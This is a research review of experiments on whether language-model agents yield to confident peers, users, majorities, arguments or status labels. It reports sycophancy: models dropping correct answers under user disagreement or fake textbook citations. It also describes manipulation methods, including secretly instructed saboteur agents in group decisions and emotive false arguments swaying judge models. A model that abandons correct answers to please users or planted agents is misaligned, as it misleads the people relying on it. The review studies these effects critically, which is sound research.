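The researchers ranked the 19 wordings by how often models followed them. Six ranked significantly higher than chance would predict: talking as if to a child, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: questions, counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, and low certainty ("The capital of France might be London"). High certainty ("is definitely London") was in neither group, so adding "definitely" had no detectable benefit, although hedging made a statement less persuasive.

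Even the effect of hedging has another possible explanation. Someone who says the capital of France might be London hasn't claimed that it is, so a model that still answers "Paris" may simply have understood the sentence. The high rank of suppositions is similarly open to doubt, because a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers "London" may be accepting the premise for the sake of argument.

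Models also penalize hedging when they grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested several models, including GPT-4o, and found that they marked down answers containing phrases about how sure the writer was. They penalized doubt most, but they didn't reward certainty. In a debate, an agent that honestly admits doubt may therefore lose influence to one that states its answer plainly, even if the second agent never claims to be certain.

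### Confident messages that may be right or wrong

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, came closest to testing the effect of confident wording alone. Eight small models, with at most 9 billion parameters each, estimated how likely 45 claims were to be true. Fifteen were true, 15 were popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and 15 had no settled answer. Dhayalkar wrote a starting estimate into each model's chat history, showed the model another participant's estimate, and asked for an update. The other participant's message gave the number neutrally, added "I'm certain about this one", or added "I'm just guessing here". A fourth version was long but neutral, to separate the effect of certainty from that of length.

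Influence was measured as the share of the distance between the two estimates that a model moved towards its peer's estimate, much as in Sah's experiments with advisers. Wording changed this share significantly for most models, and message length did not explain the change. When the two estimates were at least 30 points apart, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's estimate.

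Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents that all spoke in the same style. With seven of the eight models, groups that spoke with certainty ended up giving the claims a lower probability than groups that spoke neutrally. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.35 with certain wording and 0.54 with neutral wording. Wording mattered, but we can't tell from these averages whether certainty persuades. A peer who is certain that a claim has a 20% probability of being true is arguing against it, so the average could be lower because confident low estimates were more persuasive or because confident high ones were less so. The averages also combine true, false and unsettled claims. The study's design allows a direct test, which would compare how far models moved towards certain and hesitant peers, separately for true and false claims.

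The wording of a message can also conflict with the probability it states. A participant who says they are certain that the probability is 50% expresses both confidence and doubt, and a model could reasonably respond to either.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used newer models and questions with known answers. They selected questions that a model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then objected, asking for a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. The objections used the same wording in both cases. Human raters had scored each one for how much pressure it applied, from "I disagree with that" (2.25) to "That answer is simply unacceptable" (6.00). Other objections claimed expertise or cited a textbook, also in weaker and stronger versions.

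The table shows how models responded to up to three rounds of plain disagreement, in which some users also stated an occupation. The last column shows the effect of stronger wording across all types of objection, measured in separate conversations that each had only one objection.

| Model | Gave up a right answer when asked to double-check | Gave up a right answer after disagreement | Corrected a wrong answer after disagreement | Effect of stronger wording |
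|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1% | 3% | 40% | Less yielding |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 46% | Less yielding |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 55% | 79% | None detected |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 99% | 99% | None detected |
| Ministral 3 14B | 11% | 53% | 83% | More yielding |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 56% | 84% | None detected |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 74% | 90% | None detected |

Most of these models yielded readily when a user contradicted them, but only one yielded more when the contradiction was more forceful. Each extra point of rated pressure raised the odds that Ministral 3 14B would yield by about 30%, and roughly halved the odds for the two GPT-6 models. Ministral's increase came mainly from messages that cited a textbook, where the stronger versions called the textbook definitive. For plain disagreement, where only the forcefulness varied, none of the seven models yielded detectably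 more to stronger wording, and the estimates for six suggested that they yielded less. Some of those estimates are unstable because the models rarely yielded or nearly always did.

This is the most direct evidence against the heuristic in recent models, but it has gaps. The raters scored pressure rather than certainty, and "simply unacceptable" is ruder than "That's definitely wrong" but not obviously more certain. Llama yielded so often that stronger wording could hardly make it yield more. The analysis also fitted a single trend to users who were right and users who were wrong, so it can't show whether forceful wording made the models more likely to accept true answers and less likely to accept false ones.

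Citing a source had a much larger effect than disagreeing more forcefully. DeepSeek gave up a correct answer 55% of the time after plain disagreement and 97% of the time when the user cited a nonexistent textbook.

### Peers who commit and debaters who insist

In a debate, the confident message comes from another agent. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer questions, read short replies from six simulated peers, and answer again. Each peer either committed to an answer or said something like "I am not sure". The peers who committed were split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one.

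| Model | Changed answer with no committed peers | With two | With six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Mistral | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| Llama | 44% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen | 7% | 30% | 31% |
| Gemma | 9% | 11% | 13% |

Commitment had some effect on average, but the unsure peers gave no answer at all, so each additional committed peer supplied an answer to copy rather than just sounding surer about the same one. For Qwen, almost all of the increase came with the first two committed peers. Llama changed 44% of its answers when none of the six peers committed, and slightly fewer when all six did. The peers' expressions of doubt may have caused those changes, or Llama might have changed as many answers if someone had just asked it again.

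Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested judges rather than debaters. One agent explained the true answer to a question in a neutral tone. Another defended a false answer with emotion and without admitting any doubt. A third, running on the same model, decided which was correct and rated its own confidence. The five models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge chose the false answer, giving more weight to its more confident decisions:

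weighted error rate = total confidence of wrong decisions / total confidence of all decisions

If a judge decides three cases correctly with a confidence of 0.5 each and one wrongly with a confidence of 0.9, its error rate is 25%, but weighting each case by confidence raises the rate to 37.5% (0.9 / 2.4). Agarwal and Khanna found that forceful false arguments could persuade the judge, often with high confidence. The models generally did best when each side had 90 to 120 words.

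The design doesn't show that confidence misled the judges, because the false side differed from the true side in confidence, emotion and argument. No agent defended a true answer forcefully or a false one neutrally, the two comparisons needed to separate style from content. The questions also came from a collection built around popular errors. One asked which founding club of Spain's top football league has a name beginning with "Real" and plays in white and black. The right answer is Real Union, but the persuasive agent argued for Real Madrid, a famous club that a judge might well have picked without any persuasion.

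### The receiving agent's own confidence

Wesson found that people relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) report a similar pattern in agents. They had an agent answer a multiple-choice question, showed it one peer's answer, and recorded whether it changed its own. Agents changed their answers most often when they had low confidence in their own answer and high "perceived confidence" in the peer's.

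Perceived confidence here is the probability that the receiving agent had assigned to the peer's answer before seeing it, and does not depend on how the peer expressed itself. Agents moved more readily to answers they already found plausible. They flipped 48% of the time when the peer gave their second choice and 29% when it gave the option they thought least likely. In another version, the researchers told agents about the peer's background, which also did not indicate how sure the peer was. Agents flipped 51% of the time when told the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when told it had a high school diploma.

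This pattern would appear even if agents ignored confidence. Suppose that reading a peer's answer always multiplies the odds of that answer, relative to the agent's current one, by five. An agent that gives its first choice 45% and its second 40% will switch if a peer gives the second answer, because the odds rise from 0.89 to 1 to 4.4 to 1. An agent that gives them 80% and 10% will keep its first choice, because the odds rise only from 0.125 to 1 to 0.63 to 1.

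Models that are certain of an answer are only somewhat less likely to yield when a user objects. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often models yielded across all questions with how often they yielded on questions where they had shown no uncertainty. Mistral 3.2 24B yielded on 19.8% of economics questions overall and on 13.5% of those where it was certain. For Qwen 2.5 32B on medical diagnosis, the figures were 52.3% and 48.9%, so doubt about the answer explains little of its yielding.

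Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, varied how uncertain the evidence was. They gave each of nine models one clue of its own and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and stated the accuracy of each in the prompt. They could then calculate how much weight each piece of evidence deserved, with 1 meaning that a model gave it the ideal weight. In a medical task with 67% accuracy and an investment task with 70%, models gave all the evidence too little weight. In a legal task with 55% accuracy, they gave the advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards social conformity when uncertainty is high.

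A simpler explanation may be that the models treated every adviser as about 58% accurate, whatever the prompt said. They would then overweight advisers who are right 55% of the time and underweight those who are right 67% or 70% of the time. That wouldn't explain why the models discounted their own clue in the legal task, but each level of uncertainty was paired with a different subject, so something about legal cases could be responsible. The advisers gave verdicts without saying how sure they were, so the result concerns when agents rely on others, not whether they prefer confident advisers.

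### Why a model might yield to confidence

If confidence does sway models, they may have learned this from human text. People tend to accept firm statements and question hesitant ones, and a model that learns to predict what people write could learn to do the same. Du, Wastl and colleagues provide some support for this by comparing models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions and be helpful. The untuned models were generally at least as likely as the tuned ones to accept false statements, which suggests that tuning is not the only source of yielding, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted 18% more than the untuned one. But an untuned model may also repeat that London is the capital of France just to stay consistent with the text before it, whether or not that text is confidently worded.

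Another explanation is that training on human ratings makes models agreeable, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If so, models should yield more to users than to anyone else, and more when the user will see the reply. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested both predictions with four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models followed an unsupported wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But they followed credible outside sources more often than they followed the user, and it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply.

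Evidence on whether social pressure makes models conform is mixed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that it does, and notes that few experiments vary the conditions that create this pressure, such as whether answers are public or whether the relationship will continue. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removed the speaker but kept the suggested answer in the prompt, and concluded that most conformity remains. Neither a wish to please nor a speaker's confidence can explain the conformity that remains, because nobody asserted the answer.

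The remaining explanation is that agents reasonably infer that a peer who sounds sure probably knows more. Models can take a source's reliability into account when the prompt states it. In Shapira's experiments, they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. This does not show whether they also treat certainty as a sign of reliability. Among agents it would be a poor sign, because stated confidence tracks accuracy only weakly.

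Agreeableness and inference may also be hard to separate inside a model. Shapira and colleagues found a small set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported deference to users in open models. Setting them to zero reduced that deference but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 deferred less than Claude Sonnet 5 to both users and credible sources. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

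Experiments could still distinguish the explanations. *BASIL* (2025) attributes the same belief first to a third party and then to the user, and measures how much further the model moves for the user. Adding hedged and confident versions of each message to this method would show whether certainty matters only when there is a user to please. Another test would show an agent several rounds in which a peer is right whenever it hedges and wrong whenever it sounds certain. An agent that infers knowledge from confidence should learn to trust this peer's hedged answers, while one that repeats a pattern from human text should keep following the confident ones.

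## Evidence that agents follow majorities and arguments more than confidence

An agent that changes its answer after reading a confident peer may be responding to something other than the confidence. It might have changed its answer anyway when asked a second time, copied an answer that several peers shared, or found the peer's argument convincing. These influences are large, and they occur even when no peer sounds certain.

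### Flips with no peers to follow

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then studied 1,040 on which the agents had disagreed, for a total of 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, they reminded the agent of its first answer and asked it to reconsider under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. This let them classify each change of answer by the least peer information needed to produce it.

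| What it took for the agent to flip | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 23.5% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 30.7% | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 35.9% |

Agents changed their answers without seeing any peers' answers in 37% of the cases, twice as often as they changed them only after seeing peers' answers. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 55% also changed when they saw none, though not always to the same answer. An experiment that counts every change as conformity can therefore greatly overstate conformity. Qu's Llama agents often changed their answers even when no peer had committed to one, and these results support the suspicion that they were reacting partly to being asked again.

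The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Rates also differ greatly between models. On questions where copies of the same model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (48%) when it could see its peers' answers, which may have stabilized its own.

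### Flips with no speaker

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* tested whether models follow suggestions not attributed to anyone. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven collections, then answered them again with an added block of text, usually six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

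| Inserted text | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders that suggest no answer | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", from numbered people | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", from nobody | 66.5% |
| Mildly hedged remarks from named people | 66.8% |
| "The answer is B", from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the lines to an expert panel raised their effect by only 13 percentage points compared with leaving them unattributed. Even lines attributed to a "corrupted log" made the models give up 67.7% of their right answers. When unattributed lines asserted the right answer, models that had been wrong adopted it 63.1% of the time. Lines naming an option that didn't exist had little effect (15.2%), so the models usually needed a real alternative to move to.

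These results don't rule out the confidence heuristic. "The answer is B" expresses certainty even when it isn't attributed to a speaker. A model that gives extra weight to categorical statements, whoever makes them, would still be judging them by how confidently they are worded.

One comparison does bear on how confidently the answer was worded. The models gave up 55.1% of their right answers when named people flatly stated a different answer, and 66.8% when the named people used phrases like "I'm fairly sure" and "I think". If certainty had persuaded these models, the flat statements should have changed more of their right answers. But the hedged version also introduced the speakers as people who had discussed the question, which may have made their agreement look more considered, and "fairly sure" expresses only a little doubt.

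### How many peers agree

The number of peers behind an answer has a much clearer effect. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which a GPT-4o agent had started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked to reconsider. They then showed each agent the answers of four peers. The share of agents that ended up right was 5.6% when none of the peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. The peers gave no reasons and expressed no confidence, so neither could have caused the difference.

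The number of peers behind each answer also predicted which agents would wrongly give in. Among agents that started with the right answer and kept it when alone, a statistical model that used only the pattern of peers' answers predicted switches to a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.79. A model that used the agent's own confidence and other features unrelated to peer support did no better than chance (0.48). An agent's own doubt added little here, though it mattered in Cho's experiment.

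In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that makes the final decision after reading five peers' answers and arguments. They secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models resisted one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

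An agent that doesn't know about the saboteurs has good reason to side with the majority. If five independent peers choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, an answer with three supporters is right 70% of the time, one with four 93%, and one with five 99%. This reasoning fails when peers make the same mistakes. Ko's saboteurs did so on instruction, and copies of one model often do.

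Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions for measuring conformity. They tested 11 models, some much larger than those in most of these experiments. When six peers first gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 405B missed 10% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, GPT-4o missed 24%, and the small Qwen2-7B missed 95%. The researchers did not have models answer a second time without peers, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with the peers.

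Conformity generally grew with the size of the majority, but the largest effect that Weng and colleagues highlight occurred when peers who had answered earlier questions wrongly now gave the right answer. Llama3-70B missed 70% of the questions it had got right alone when all six peers did this, and 33% when only three did. It was apparently rejecting the group because of its bad record, so these figures don't measure how readily a model follows a wrong majority.

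Agents may also respond to repeated text without counting who wrote it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports a separate test in which two models gave up 91.6% of their right answers after a single unattributed wrong line, compared with 51.3% after a single named speaker. With six lines, they gave up 74.7% when the same line was repeated and 62.7% when the lines came from six different speakers. If the models had counted each speaker as a vote, six speakers should have been more persuasive than one repeated line.

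### What the argument adds

*Who Convinced Whom?* measures the influence of arguments in debates among three copies of one model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. Each debate used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. To separate the effect of peers from the effect of thinking again, the study included a matched group of agents that had the same questions and number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

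They measured how strongly an agent leaned towards a peer's answer *Y* over its own earlier answer *X*:

margin = log p(Y) − log p(X)

On Qwen, a peer's answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.8. The peer's reasoning, without the line that stated the final answer, raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. The reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the two increases combined. Its share was 60% on Gemma, and between 66% and 70% on moral questions for all three models. Trouche and colleagues similarly concluded that arguments explain the success of human groups better than confidence does.

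The 69% probably overstates the influence of the argument itself. Reasoning usually reveals the answer even without the last line, so the message with only reasoning still conveyed an answer. When the researchers removed the reasoning, they also removed phrases that show how sure an agent is, such as "clearly" and "I'm not certain", so any influence of confident wording counts towards the reasoning's share.

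Hao and colleagues partly separated the effect of assertion from that of argument. They chose 500 cases likely to mislead GPT-4o, told the agent that its previous answer was correct, and showed it one peer's wrong answer. The peer's message came in four versions. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
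| Only the answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic remarks | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A peer's claim that its answer was correct made no detectable difference to GPT-4o, but it raised Qwen3-Plus's adoption rate by 14.4 points. This is a limited test of confidence, since a peer who gives an answer already implies that it is correct. A plausible argument beat the bare claim by 13 to 22 points for all three models. Length alone probably doesn't explain this for DeepSeek and Qwen, because generic remarks that merely said the answer seemed suitable were also much longer than the claim and didn't persuade those models more. GPT-4o, however, was swayed by the generic remarks.

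The experiments by Ko and colleagues also suggest that better and longer arguments have more influence. A Qwen2.5 7B agent lost more accuracy to saboteurs running on the larger 14B version than to copies of itself. A single saboteur also did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. On a test of social bias, the longer message lowered the 7B agent's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowered the 14B agent's accuracy by about 10 points on questions that gave enough information to answer them, but had little effect on ambiguous ones.

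When three saboteurs stressed their expertise or argued in formal logical terms, the 14B agent did worse on academic questions than when they argued neutrally. Neither style did further harm to the 7B agent. A message that stresses expertise probably also sounds more certain, so the 14B agent may have been responding partly to confidence. Confidence may also explain part of the stronger saboteurs' effect, since they may have written more confidently as well as more cleverly.

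### When an agent decides

*Who Convinced Whom?* also examines when agents change their answers during a debate. The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut them off at various points, and forced the agent to answer immediately. Even before the agent had written any reasoning of its own, the forced answer often matched the new answer from its full response.

| Model | Flips already settled after reading peers | Flips already settled in solitary reflection |
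|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers therefore justifies a choice they would already have made. This may have happened in Du and colleagues' treasure problem, where an agent agreed with the right total without showing a calculation. A model processes its peers' arguments while reading them, so a good argument may have convinced it before it wrote anything. It may also have responded to a confident tone, and the timing of the decision can't distinguish between these possibilities.

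Asking agents why they changed their answers doesn't settle what influenced them either. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* asked models to explain flips that had followed unattributed text, and 95% of the explanations only gave reasons for the new answer. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which the models had conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. A transcript in which no agent mentions a peer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that confidence had no effect.

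### Who the agent thinks is speaking

Information about the source changes a message's influence even when the wording stays the same. In one experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a note described the peer as a tenured professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma, while changing the member of the public to a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2.

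A professor with a poor record had less influence on all three models than a peer with no description. As in Shapira's experiments, the models took account of reliability when the prompt stated it. This experiment didn't require them to work out a peer's record from its past answers, which is harder.

The researchers also switched labels so that an agent saw a peer's response as its own earlier one. This multiplied the odds that the agent would give that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the text within the prompt had little effect. Agents therefore give extra weight to responses labeled as their own, which limits how much any peer, confident or not, can sway them.

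Group labels have a similar effect. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers all gave. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The groups were humans and AI systems, different model families, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The models resisted outsiders most when the groups were meaningless colors, switching to the other color's answer only 4.2% of the time.

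One correct peer didn't reliably help models resist a wrong majority. Models followed the majority even more often (21.4%) when it came from their own group and the correct peer came from the other. A correct peer from the same group as the majority made no detectable difference.

These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity to unlabeled peers fell to 6.7%, and when the majority was unanimous, group membership no longer made a detectable difference on average. Agents in a debate usually write out their reasoning, so labels may matter less there. In the other study, agents had often decided to change their answers before writing any reasoning. Reasoning may have helped less in that study because the agents had already reasoned about the question in the first round.

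### Three agents that count as one

When agents follow one another, their agreement increases more than their accuracy. In the debates in *Who Convinced Whom?*, the majority answer after three rounds was right 1.2 percentage points more often than the initial vote on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after only reflecting. The rate was 9.8% after debate and 6.6% after reflection on Qwen, 19.2% and 11.8% on Llama, and 3.6 points higher after debate on Gemma.

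When the agents' first answers split two to one and the debate ended in full agreement, the group settled on the initial majority's answer between 73% and 83% of the time.

The researchers use the number of effective voters to describe how much independence is left. They score each agent as right or wrong on each question and estimate ρ, the correlation between the agents' results. For three agents:

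effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of three independent votes has a third of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average has (1 + 2ρ) / 3 of a single vote's variance, the same as the average of 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent votes. Three uncorrelated agents therefore count as three voters, three with a correlation of 0.5 count as one and a half, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one.

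On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, which means a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that only reflected counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

A group with a value near 1 can still know more than one agent did at the start. If all three agents adopt the majority's first answer, their results become perfectly correlated, but the final answer is exactly as good as the initial vote. Their final agreement, however, adds no evidence to that vote.

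### How strong is the case against confidence?

These studies show that agents often change their answers without any sign that a peer is confident. They provide much less evidence on whether a peer's confidence matters, because most didn't vary it.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Was expressed certainty varied? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Convinced Whom?* | Answers, reasoning, credentials, track record, authorship | No | Three, with about 8 to 10 billion parameters |
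| Hao and colleagues | Peers' answers and arguments | Partly, through a claim of correctness | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-Plus |
| Ko and colleagues | Number, capability, length and style of saboteurs | Not separately | Small open models and older commercial ones, including GPT-4o |
| *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* | Speakers and repetition | Partly, alongside other changes | Six, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters |
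| Weng and colleagues | Number of peers and their past accuracy | No | Eleven older models, with up to 405 billion parameters |
| Soffer and colleagues | Group labels and credentials | No | Twelve open models |

A "no" in the third column means that the experiment provides no evidence about confidence, not that confidence had no effect. The two partial tests had conflicting results. A claim of correctness swayed Qwen3-Plus but not GPT-4o, and mildly hedged remarks persuaded small models more than unhedged remarks did. As noted earlier, hedging can reduce a message's influence, while added certainty often does little to increase it. Together, these findings suggest that confidence has a modest effect that depends on the model. The number of peers supporting an answer can have a far larger effect.

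A more decisive experiment would pit a confident minority against a less confident majority. Suppose one peer gives an answer with 95% confidence, and two others prefer the only alternative with 60% confidence each. If all three are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the lone peer's answer is right 89% of the time, because its odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the others' combined odds of 2.25 to 1. An agent that follows the majority would choose the other answer. None of these six studies made this comparison, so they can't show whether an agent would follow confidence or the majority when the two conflict.

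The results also may not carry over to stronger models, because the effect of size is inconsistent. Weng and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B followed unanimous wrong peers on 29% of the questions it had got right alone, compared with 95% for the 7B version. But in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, larger Qwen2.5 models were easier to sway with unattributed text. The 1.5B version gave up 62% of its right answers, and the 7B version gave up 92%.

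## Whether confidence gives an agent lasting influence over others

An agent that wins one exchange by sounding sure has influence but not yet status. It has status only if the other agents also favor its later answers, even when it sounds no surer than they do, and largely agree on whom to follow. People can form such a ranking because they remember one another. A language model's weights don't change while it is in use, so an agent's only information about its peers is text in its prompt, such as a transcript, a memory file or a public score.

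Status among agents therefore requires a fixed name for each agent and a record of who said what. The agents must also interact repeatedly, because reputation makes no difference between two agents that never meet again. They also need a shared ranking, which they could get from a scoreboard or form separately from the same experience. A standard debate keeps a transcript for a few rounds on one question and then discards it.

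In a group that met these conditions, researchers could easily test whether confidence earns status. They could give equally accurate agents a long series of questions, make one randomly chosen agent sound certain on the first ten, and then have every agent answer in the same style. If the others still moved further towards that agent's answers than towards anyone else's, its earlier confidence would have earned it lasting influence. None of the available studies isolates confidence in this way, so the evidence is indirect.

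### Influence without a reputation

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, come closest to linking confidence with influence, though only within single discussions. Five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and the researchers estimated how much each agent's initial beliefs contributed to the final ones. The main predictor of an agent's influence was its confidence, especially relative to the other agents. They calculated confidence from the probabilities *s* that the agent initially gave to the *d* possible answers:

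confidence = 1 − H(s) / log d

H is entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Confidence is 0 if the agent gives every answer the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one answer. The agents did not tell one another these probabilities, so this measure is closer to private confidence than to stated confidence. Agents that put more probability on the right answer also had more influence, which may be partly because they made better arguments.

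Confident agents moved less towards their peers' views, and the agents that moved least had the most influence. Suppose one agent thinks an answer 90% likely and another thinks it 10% likely. In each round, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves four tenths of the way towards the first. They eventually meet at 74%, which is 80% of the way from the second agent's starting estimate to the first's, so the first has 80% of the influence. The second agent might have moved just as far towards any other peer, so its movement needn't reflect respect for the first. Influence also shifted between agents from one question to the next, whereas an agent with status should keep its influence across questions.

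Even when an advantage carries over, it may not come from reputation. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a mix of 24 agents, such as eight copies each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, play a game with no right answer. Each agent's memory started out filled with a meaningless five-letter label unique to its model. At every step, one random agent said a label and another added it to its memory. Agents remembered the last 20 labels they had heard, but not who had said them.

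In all seven model families, groups settled most often on the strongest model's label. With Gemma 4, the largest version's label won 78% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The exchanges included no statements of confidence and did not identify the speakers. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to the stronger models' tendency to repeat the most common label in their own memory, which makes their choices harder to change. So if a mixed group repeatedly adopts a strong model's choices, that alone doesn't show that the other models have learned to defer to it.

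### Labels that assign status

Researchers can also give an agent high status directly and measure the effect. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two agents rate how positive a movie review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Each condition had about 500 trials.

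| First agent | Second agent | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-4.1 nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

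Between identical models, labels alone produced a gap of 35 percentage points in how often they deferred. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh labels, because the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, deferred about three quarters of the time whatever its label. But the stronger model, GPT-4.1 nano, deferred just as often when the labels were equal, so capability alone did not determine which model deferred more. GPT-4.1 nano also deferred more to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to a copy of itself, possibly because an agent could defer only when the two ratings differed, and copies of one model probably agree more often than different models do.

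When the models differed, the senior label made its holder defer less. It cut GPT-4.1 nano's rate of deference from 76% to 37% without making GPT-3.5 Turbo defer more. Bause's confident agents were similarly stubborn. But the labels came with instructions about whose judgment took precedence. In a pilot that described only the agents' credentials, the gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents may therefore have been responding more to the instructions than to expertise.

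The senior agents did not get their label by sounding confident, and each pair met only once, so the study can't show how status arises or whether it lasts. The models were also small or already old when the study appeared.

Larger models did respond to a bare description of the source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions and showed them answers attributed to one to nine experts, friends or language models. These answers were right half the time, whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine sources had given it.

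| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. Friends had about as much effect as other language models, so the advisers' expertise mattered, not whether they were human. No condition presented a language model as an expert. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models changed their initial answers only 7% to 13% of the time, but 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer.

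An expert label immediately gives every agent that reads it the same ranking, whether or not the source deserves it, whereas a ranking based on confidence would have to develop through the agents' own interactions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, a stated track record counted for more than credentials, so agents that kept such records might stop trusting a source whose confidence was unfounded.

### Teams that know who the expert is

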